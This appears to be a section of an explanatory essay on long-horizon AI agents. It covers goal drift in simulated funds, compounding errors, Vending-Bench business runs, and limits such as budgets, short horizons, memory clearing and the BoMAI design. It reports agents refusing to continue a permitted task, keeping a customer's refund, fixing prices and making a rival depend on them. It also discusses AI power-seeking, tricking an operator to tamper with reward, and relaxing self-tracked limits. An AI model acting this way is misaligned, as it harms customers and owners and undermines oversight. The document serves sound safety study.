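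It can be hard to tell from an agent's behaviour which of these has happened. Suppose the owner tells her assistant to maximise the shop's income, and after thirty weeks it stops ordering milk. It may have found that milk loses money, in which case it is still pursuing income. It may have stopped acting on her instruction. Or it may have misread the stock list and be wrong about how much milk is left. To find out, she could change one thing at a time and see whether the orders start again.

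| Why it stopped | Milk becomes more profitable | She repeats the instruction | She corrects the stock list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk loses money | orders again | no change | no change |
| It no longer acts on the instruction | no change | orders again | no change |
| It misread the stock list | no change | no change | orders again |

In practice, an agent may just be copying its own recent steps, in which case repeating the instruction may not help. A tester would have to change the record of those steps instead.

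### Keeping a goal under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. Each round was one quarter, in which the model received new prices and bought or sold shares. Some shares suited one goal and some the other, so the model couldn't pursue both. News articles and emails from clients and staff contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch to it.

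The drift score was the drop in the share of its money that a model invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. A drop from 80 to 60 per cent gave a score of 0.2. The tests covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each setting. After 30 quarters, the scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions.

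Adding a few sentences to the instructions, telling the model that this was its only goal and to ignore the other one, removed nearly all of this drift. So the models probably remembered the goal but may have taken the emails as reasons to balance it against something else, as a human manager might if clients complained.

A harder version first gave the model a temporary goal of building up profits until the fund reached a certain size. The model then had to switch to low emissions and sell the shares with high emissions. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the final goal in its purchases in all 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters.

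Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely the right shares after the switch but failed to sell many of the old ones. If it had still been pursuing profit, it should also have kept buying profitable shares, so it seems to have left the new task unfinished rather than kept the old goal. GPT-4o mini is more likely to have lost the goal. When the researchers added pressure and asked it at the end what its goal was, it gave a wrong or mixed answer in most runs.

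To find out what caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction alone did not explain it. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies. Random strings contain no goal, so a model that keeps producing them must be copying its record. The researchers treat this evidence as only suggestive, because most correlations between this test and the original one were not statistically significant.

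Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With explicit instructions, they all kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters under pressure, apart from small fluctuations. The researchers then had these models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had run for 30 quarters and steered away from that goal.

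Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without written reasoning continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with written reasoning usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return the fund to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so when the history also included a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters.

In that last test, most of the models put new money into the right shares but left the old holdings unchanged. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions said to use the whole budget, including shares the fund already held. The purchases suggest that the models had the right goal but carried it out badly. Unclear instructions can have a similar effect. In a related test, GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal when the instructions mentioned the existing shares, but did not fully return to it when they left this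 out.

The result that looks most like a persistent objective comes from a test in which models pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers changed the original instruction to target low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning kept pursuing profit. With written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

Copying would produce the same behaviour, though. One test would be to make the shares the model had been buying unprofitable and offer better ones. A model pursuing profit would switch, while one copying its record would keep buying the old shares.

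How readily models inherit drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where they had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's record much better than they did in the fund. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because sorting a queue leaves fewer choices than managing a portfolio.

### How small errors add up

An agent can keep its goal perfectly and still fail because it makes a mistake somewhere along the way. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, a mistake on one step doesn't affect its chances on the others, and it can't repair mistakes. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and so on:

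$$P(\text{no mistakes in } n \text{ steps})=p^{\,n}$$

If the agent's chance p of completing each step without a mistake is 0.99, it completes 100 steps without a mistake 37 per cent of the time. If p is 0.999, it does so 90 per cent of the time. The agent has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without a mistake, which is about 69 steps in the first case and 693 in the second, so raising p by less than one percentage point makes the task it can complete half the time ten times as long.

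Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. They also recognise that the formula's assumptions often fail. Many agents can check their work by observing again after each step, and an agent that repairs nine in ten of its mistakes before they matter raises its p from 0.99 to an effective 0.999.

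One experiment tested execution separately from planning. Seven models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, were each given a list of common words with a number for each word. They then received one word at a time and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes by the fifteenth step. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per step, about 86 per cent of its runs would have been free of mistakes at that point.

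The chance of a mistake rose during the run, partly because the text grew longer and partly because of the models' own earlier errors. Accuracy on the hundredth step fell when the earlier answers were rewritten to contain more mistakes. Some much larger models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at that step when the earlier answers were correct, but they too got worse as those answers contained more errors.

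This effect, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*, makes further mistakes more likely after the first. It can't explain the first mistake in a run, because there is no earlier mistake to copy. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of error on each step until its first mistake and a 10 per cent chance from then on. Over 100 steps, it still has a 37 per cent chance of a perfect run, but it makes 4.3 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if the chance of error had stayed at 1 per cent.

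The Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers and was removed from the record after each step, which may explain the result. Models without written reasoning also did better when they were shown only the most recent steps. That works for a running total, because the model needs only the last total, but it would be risky in a task where an instruction from the beginning still matters.

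Written reasoning also let models do more in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add more than six without writing out its working.

These are plain errors. The models kept trying to add the numbers, and correcting the record made them more accurate without any change to the goal. But the cause resembles the one in the fund experiments. In both cases a model continues the pattern of its earlier steps, so it can copy a wrong sum in much the same way as a wrong investment.

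Newer agents still leave many tasks almost finished. In Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 fully solved 40 per cent of 30 programming tasks, plus or minus 16 points, but its average completion, which gives credit for partial solutions, was 81 per cent. The tasks differ too much for the formula to apply directly, but an agent can do most of the work correctly and still fail a test that requires all of it.

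### Running a business for a simulated year

The longest of these tests ask an agent to run a business. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave models a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. Each model had five runs, and its score was the money and unsold stock it had at the end.

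Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, more than twice the $844 of the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. On average its sales stopped after 102 days, and every other model also had runs that broke down.

Failures often began with a simple mistake. The agent tried to restock the vending machine on the morning of the delivery date its supplier had given, before the goods had arrived. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned its objective after this error, when it could have checked again later. It declared the business closed, reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime, and refused to continue even though the simulation kept telling it to.

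In another breakdown, Claude 3.5 Haiku spent weeks sending a supplier increasingly wild legal threats over goods that had in fact arrived. It kept pursuing a refund at the expense of the business. In its worst run, o3-mini kept writing that it would move to the next day but no longer used the format required to do so, and lost about 1,300 messages this way. Its stated intention was still sensible, so this looks like an error of execution.

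In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up but later recovered. It inferred from the date on a delivery email that the goods had arrived, and it made some more sales. In this case, correcting the mistaken belief about the delivery was enough to bring the agent back to its task.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether the agents failed because their memory was full. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens, plus any notes it looked up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after reaching that limit. Across the models, the day an agent reached the limit was hardly correlated with the day it stopped selling. When they varied the limit for GPT-4o mini, it did worse with more memory.

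Scores have since risen a lot. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. This version counts only the money at the end, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. By late July 2026, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 led with an average of $11,182 over five runs, each of which took 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Developers have released newer models since then.

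The misbehaviour in these later runs looks quite different. TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, explaining that "every dollar matters". *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, by Andon Labs, the company behind the test, reports that a model planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In some of the company's other business simulations, the same model fixed prices in 9 of 12 runs. These agents seem to have pursued the goal of making money throughout, but in ways that most owners would not want.

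Other cases are harder to classify. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that when three models ran competing vending machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. It may have lost track of the agreement or undercut its rivals on purpose. A tester could help distinguish the two by making it unprofitable to break the agreement. An agent seeking profit would then keep to it, while a forgetful one would break it about as often as before.

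A lower score doesn't necessarily mean an agent is less able to keep to its goal, either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 was less deceptive than earlier Claude models and also earned less. It may have earned less partly because it refused to use some profitable tactics. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes one of several business simulations from that year, similarly notes that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails, so its simulation goes beyond them.

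The last weeks of the year in *Vending-Bench 2* would be a good place to check whether an agent is still maximising its final balance. Unsold drinks are worth nothing at the end, so such an agent should let its stock run down, as the fishing agent did before its licence expired. An agent that keeps reordering out of habit will finish with a lot of unsold stock.

### When each action looks acceptable

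OpenAI has met the same difficulty outside simulations. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes unwanted behaviour during limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long tasks. OpenAI concluded that reviewing actions one at a time was no longer enough, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to an outcome nobody would approve, as the shop owner's three contracts did.

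OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. An agent can therefore keep its goal but forget a restriction on how to pursue it. Such an agent would get a drift score of zero in the fund experiments, because they measure only which goal its investments serve.

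## Which limits do bound what a replanning agent can reach?

A cumulative budget limits the total an agent can use or change, and an objective that ends on a fixed date removes the agent's reason to prepare for anything later. Taking smaller steps, reviewing the agent more often and clearing its memory limit it much less, because it can often follow the same plan under all three. We can try each limit on the shop, where the assistant gives up three days' income to sign three contracts, commits 90 per cent of the supply, and then earns 5 a day instead of 1.

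### Smaller steps and more frequent review

A smaller step does less harm before somebody reviews it, and frequent review catches errors sooner. If the assistant makes a mistake that costs the shop 1 unit a day until the owner notices, the shop loses 1 unit with daily review and 7 with weekly review. But limiting the size of each step and the time between reviews doesn't limit where a series of approved steps can lead.

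Smaller steps can put a goal out of reach if each step takes time. Suppose the owner splits every contract into ten parts of 3 per cent, and the assistant can sign only one part a day. The plan now takes 30 days without income, so only an assistant that looks at least 38 days ahead would find it profitable. But if the assistant can sign ten parts a day, the plan takes three days as before, and the owner has thirty signatures to check instead of three.

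Review also takes time. In the comments on Drexler's open-agency post, one commenter doubted that such an arrangement could decide fast enough for urgent work. Another replied that AI systems could do much of the evaluation, and guessed that this would take 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware.

### A budget that counts every cycle

Suppose the owner lets the assistant commit at most 50 per cent of the supply. The first contract would bring the total to 30 per cent and the second to 60, so the assistant can never sign all three contracts. Signing the first would cost a day's income and bring no later gain. An assistant that accounts for the limit therefore reorders from the start, however far ahead it looks.

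An agent that doesn't know the limit signs the first contract and learns of the limit only when it proposes the second. It stays within the budget, but the shop has lost a day's income and has a contract it can't use, so it is better to give the agent the limit before it plans.

The total has to include everything still in force. If the owner resets the count each month while earlier contracts are still running, a patient assistant can sign one contract a month and reach 90 per cent without any month's count exceeding 50 per cent. Three employees with separate budgets of 50 per cent could together reach 90 per cent in a day.

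A budget also leaves the agent free to do anything below the limit, and anything the budget doesn't measure. The assistant that receives 0.1 for each extra per cent it commits will commit the full 50 per cent. If it could earn the same by taking out loans, it might borrow instead.

An agent should not be the one to track its own budget. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language-model agents as a learned core attached to ordinary software, with part of the control in the software. This makes governance easier, although the connection between the two can become a bottleneck. The budget could be kept in that software, where the model can't change it.

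### End dates and separate mandates

A three-day optimisation horizon keeps the assistant from signing the contracts, but it also prevents investments the owner would welcome. It doesn't bound what an agent can reach if the agent gains something at every step, like the one in the corridor.

A fixed end date can mean that the agent stops acting on that date, or that its objective stops counting results then. The date limits how much the agent prepares for the future only if the objective ends too. Suppose the assistant leaves after three days, but its objective counts the shop's income for ten. If it signs all three contracts, its successor earns 5 a day for the remaining seven days, for a total of 35. If it reorders, the total is 10, so it signs the contracts.

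Even then, the agent can do whatever increases its return before the date. An assistant with a thirty-day job signs contracts in the first three days and earns 135 instead of 30. The supply is still committed on day 31, but the assistant has no reason to care whether the contracts are still useful. It may also use up the stock near the end, as the fishing agent did.

The owner could instead give the assistant a series of three-day mandates and judge each one only on its own takings. The assistant would then never start on the contracts, for the same reason as with a three-day horizon.

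This can change if a mandate also gets credit for the position it leaves behind. Suppose the owner adds the next day's takings to each mandate's score. Signing now scores 5 and reordering scores 4, as with a four-day horizon, so the assistant signs. The owner might unintentionally give the same credit by keeping the assistants whose mandates preceded good weeks.

What an agent can reach also depends on where it starts. If someone has already signed one contract, an agent with a three-day mandate will sign the other two. A short mandate limits only what the agent can profitably do from its starting position, so it doesn't guarantee a small result.

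### An agent whose objective ends with its episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe a theoretical agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), that maximises reward only within the current episode, which can contain many steps. They were concerned that a very capable agent maximising reward over an unlimited future might take power from people to control its own reward.

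BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When she presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn 0. A time limit ends the episode if she never presses the button. BoMAI can affect the outside world only after its last reward of the episode, so those effects shouldn't be able to raise that reward.

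BoMAI keeps its whole history across episodes and uses it to pick the most probable model of the world before each new one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions. This happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn more from the mentor, and it becomes rare over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, provided that the models it considers include the true ones of the world and the mentor.

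The sealed room alone doesn't make BoMAI safe, because the agent could be wrong about where its reward comes from. It might believe the reward is the number stored in the computer, rather than the number the operator gave. If nobody has tampered with the computer, both beliefs fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent with the mistaken belief might trick the operator into starting something that changes the stored number after she leaves.

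To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues penalise models of the world that need a lot of memory to calculate what happens during an episode. They give each model an initial weight proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}$$

where ℓ is the number of memory cells it may use within an episode and β lies between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells make a model 1,024 times less likely at the start, other things being equal. A model can save cells by treating the outside world as frozen during the episode and updating it afterwards, when memory is free. In such a model, changing the outside world can't raise the current episode's reward.

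They prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually plans only with models in which its steps can't affect its reward through the outside world. This requires more assumptions:

- Any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events do affect the reward must need more memory than the true model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
- No information leaves the room while the door is closed.

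The assumption about memory is the least certain. In the journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen and colleagues found that, among better-than-average programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. They present this as preliminary evidence. The guarantee also holds only eventually, so BoMAI could plan with a dangerous model in its early episodes.

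Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers can use its main features in practical systems. But while BoMAI explicitly maximises a formula that covers only the current episode, a trained network might have learned aims that extend beyond it, and putting the network in the same room wouldn't remove them.

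Inside the room, BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, which may not be correct. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a fault that developers could fix by trial and error, because the agent has no aims outside the room. The design also requires the operator to score the work before anyone tries it in the world. If she asked BoMAI which supplier to use, she would have to score the advice before placing an order.

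### Clearing the agent's memory

BoMAI remembers everything but has no reason to prepare for later episodes. The four-day shop assistant, however, can continue a plan from one day to the next even if the owner erases its memory every night. On day 2 it finds one contract in the files, works out that signing the other two is worthwhile, and signs the second. It doesn't need to remember its plan because it can recalculate it from the state of the shop.

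Clearing an agent's memory helps more when the problem comes from the agent's own record. Some language models copied earlier mistakes or a predecessor's abandoned goal, which they can't do if that record is hidden from them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), also by Drexler, adds that separate decisions make it harder for several AI systems to work together against their users. He recommends using fixed models for a series of problems, so that their decisions are in effect "history-blind". But several assistants with the same objective could still complete the contracts one after another, without communicating, if each could read the files.

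An agent that forgets also loses lessons and restrictions from earlier mandates. An owner who told yesterday's assistant not to use a certain supplier has to tell today's assistant again.

### Approving the intended end

The owner can also ask where the assistant's plan leads before she approves its next step. On day 1, the four-day plan leads to three contracts, 90 per cent of the supply committed and an income of 5. She can refuse the plan before the first signature, even though one contract of 30 per cent is within her daily limit.

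This works when the assistant has planned the end and reports it correctly. An assistant that takes one more per cent every day for a payment of 0.1 may plan only a day ahead, so it will truthfully report a small change each time. The agent in the corridor would also report that it intended to move two cells, and could keep reporting this until it had crossed all 100. The approver therefore has to compare each intended end with the last position she accepted as a whole, or she will be approving small steps again.

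She also needs to understand the plan. If she chooses one of eight plans, her choice gives the planner no more information than the answers to three yes-or-no questions. She may never have considered many other details of the plan she chose.

### Comparing a short horizon with a long one

The earlier results suggest a way to find the steps that need this closer look, though it is not an established method. Before each step, the agent's choice is computed twice, once with a short horizon and once with its full horizon. If the choices differ and everything else is the same, the agent chose the step for its later effect. The approver should see that effect before she decides.

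On day 1 in the shop, reordering comes out best in a one-day calculation and signing comes out best in a four-day one. Trying every horizon in between also shows when the benefit of signing arrives. The recommendation changes at a horizon of four days with no contracts, three days with one contract, and two days with two. In each case the benefit comes on day 4, so the owner can ask what will happen that day.

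The short calculation must leave out any terminal value or bonus that represents later results. A one-day assistant with a good value function signs too, so comparing it with a four-day assistant would reveal nothing.

An approver needs a threshold for ignoring small differences. In the example with the single number x, an agent at 1 that counts only its move and the penalty on the next state moves by −0.5. If it looks two steps ahead, it moves by −0.6. Under the shorter calculation, the second move is slightly worse, with a total of 0.76 instead of 0.75. An approver could ignore this sacrifice of about 1 per cent but investigate the assistant's signature, which gives up a whole day's income.

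Agreement between the two calculations doesn't show that a step is harmless. If a supplier pays 2 for a signature, an assistant that looks one day ahead signs for the money, and one that looks four days ahead signs for the money and the later income. Both sign, so the check raises no alarm, even though signing moves the shop towards the commitment. The check also misses the daily payments of 0.1, because taking them is best at either horizon. A cumulative budget would catch both cases.

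An engineer can change an explicit planner's horizon without changing its model, state or objective, but a trained language model has no horizon setting. Someone could ask it what it would do if only today mattered, but its answer might reflect what people usually do in that situation, or an attempt to hide a longer aim. Developers could also train a second, myopic model and compare the two, but chance differences in training might make the models disagree, and habits learned from the same examples might make them agree. Disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate a trained model, but it doesn't measure the model's horizon.

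### Can bounded tasks remove the reason to seek power?

Drexler combines several of these limits in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his synthesis of two years of essays. He contends that bounded tasks "don't engender convergent instrumental goals", which are aims such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown that help with almost any final goal. He agrees that an agent persistently pursuing an unbounded goal would tend to adopt them. But an agent can finish an assignment that has a deadline and a budget, and doing it well means using fewer resources.

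He has held a version of this view for years. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described AI systems as performing services "in bounded time with bounded resources". *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, specifies that the bounds apply to a system's authority and resources, not its capability. The shop assistant could be highly capable, as long as it couldn't commit more supply than the owner allowed.

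In that essay, Drexler also explains that he doesn't expect AI models to have a drive to survive by default, because developers select them for performing tasks well, whereas evolution favoured organisms that kept themselves alive. He accepts that a model can learn from human writing to seek power, and that some designs could produce agents with persistent goals. He claims that highly capable systems can be organised without such agents, not that every capable system is safe, and he says his architecture leaves some failures unaddressed.

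Whether a bounded task encourages the assistant to gather resources depends on the target. Suppose the owner asks for 4 in four days with as few commitments as possible. The assistant reorders and finishes the job. If she asks for 5 in four days, it can succeed only by signing all three contracts. Both tasks have a deadline and a completion point. With the 50 per cent budget, the assistant would have to report that it can't reach 5, so the budget, not the deadline, prevents the large commitment here.

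Uncertainty can have a similar effect. If some days bring in nothing, an assistant told to maximise its chance of success has a reason to build up reserves. Penalising it for everything it uses would weaken that reason, but the owner would have to decide how much extra risk of failure to accept.

Critics of the open-agency proposal object that a designer can also put deadlines and budgets on a single agent. That seems right, so these limits don't by themselves favour an agency over an agent. But dividing the work lets one system track how much of the budget another uses, whereas an agent that tracks its own use might relax its limit.

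A commenter on Drexler's post raised a harder problem, that there is "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget". The strength of this pressure depends on the horizon, so a short horizon helps to protect a budget. Under the 50 per cent limit, an assistant that looks ten days ahead can earn 10. If the owner raised the limit to 90 per cent, it could earn 35, a gain of 25. The same change would gain 1 for an assistant that looks four days ahead and nothing for one that looks three. If persuading the owner took a day, only an assistant that looks at least six days ahead would gain by trying.

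Another commenter answered that agents caught deceiving people would lose their jobs. The first commenter replied that the problem could arise in the system as a whole even if each agent was mostly well behaved. For example, every department might honestly describe what it could do with more money, and the owner might keep expanding the ones with the best results. Total spending could then grow without any agent planning it. Drexler's main worry in *The Resource Frame* is similar. He expects selection to favour systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want, sometimes with catastrophic results.

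Limits also have to leave a system useful enough for people to choose it. *Bounded AI might be viable* points out that bounded systems can reduce catastrophic risk only if developers adopt them widely, which requires showing that the systems are capable enough. For example, a shop owner may soon drop a 50 per cent limit if rivals earn 5 a day.

### The limits compared

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves free | Main cost |
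|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps | The harm one step can do | The total over many steps | More steps to carry out and check |
| More frequent review | How long an error goes unnoticed | A plan whose every step looks acceptable | Delay and the approver's time |
| Shorter optimisation horizon | How long the agent accepts a loss for a later gain | Ends it can reach through immediate gains, or through rewards that stand for later results | Good investments, and attention to later harm |
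| Fixed end date | How long the agent acts and, if the objective ends too, which results it works for | Anything that pays before the date, including commitments that outlast it | Running things down near the end |
| Fresh objective for each mandate | Preparation for later mandates | Anything that pays within one mandate | Investments that pay only across mandates |
| No memory between mandates | Errors and plans that exist only in the agent's record | Plans it can calculate again from the current state | Lost lessons and restrictions |
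| Cumulative budget | The total of whatever the budget measures | Anything below the limit or outside the measure | Useful plans that need more |
| Approval of the intended end | Ends the agent plans and reports correctly | Unplanned accumulation and misreported plans | The approver has to understand the whole plan |
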